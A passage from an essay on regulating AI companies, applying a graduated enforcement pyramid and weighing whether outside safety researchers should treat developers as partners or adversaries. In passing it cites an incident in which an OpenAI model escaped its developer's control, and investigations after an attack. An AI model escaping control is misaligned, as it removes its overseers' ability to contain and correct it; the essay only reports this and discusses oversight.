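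In the real case, according to Representative Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer the two members of Congress who asked. They had no next step to take. OpenAI's prompt, detailed account of its model's escape on 20 September would have given a regulator reason to move back down the pyramid.

The biggest weakness of this approach for AI is that it is slow. If each step took a month, the regulator would reach suspension in the fifth month, but OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6 Astra's successor about a month after Astra itself. If the harm would be irreversible, the regulator should begin with a short halt and try to persuade the company during it. Another weakness is that regulators who cooperate with the same few companies for years may become too friendly with them. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat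 in the negotiations.

### Partners or adversaries

AI safety researchers are now arguing about whether the companies still deserve to be treated gently at first. Critics of the gentle approach say many outside researchers have friends at the companies whom they know to be capable and well-meaning, and so think well of the companies too. These researchers tend to respond to each new essay or incident report with thanks and polite questions. The critics think the AI race pushes companies towards tactics they could defend if caught, such as limiting what an outside investigator may examine. One critic wants investigators to refuse any work whose limits they can't disclose, and wants the public to give companies no credit for essays and statements.

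That critic would soften in response to acts that require sacrifice, and estimated the chance that at least one leading developer would do each within a year. The estimates include 1% for steadily backing a bill to pause AI development if other countries agreed to do the same, 10% for giving up all approval rights over outside evaluators' publications, and 20% for publishing an account of an incident before any outsider discovers it. The last two look too low. Anthropic had already disclosed its own break-ins, and METR had published its report on four companies' internal models without needing their approval, though the companies could redact it.

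Researchers who prefer partnership can point to the access it has produced. METR needed the four companies' consent for that report, and a hostile team might not have got the extra visits that OpenAI allowed its investigators after the Hugging Face attack. The critic also concedes that public shaming could frighten off whistleblowers, and that pressing the most open companies hardest could make them less open.

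The Hugging Face investigation also suggests a limit to partnership, because it covered the models' conduct but not the executives'. A company has more reason to want help understanding its models than help investigating its managers. Researchers who need continued access are therefore well placed to study the models, while courts, regulators and journalists, who don't need the company's goodwill, are better placed to question its leaders. This division of work fails if the public mistakes a friendly technical report for a verdict on the company, so investigators should list near the top of each report the questions they agreed not to ask.
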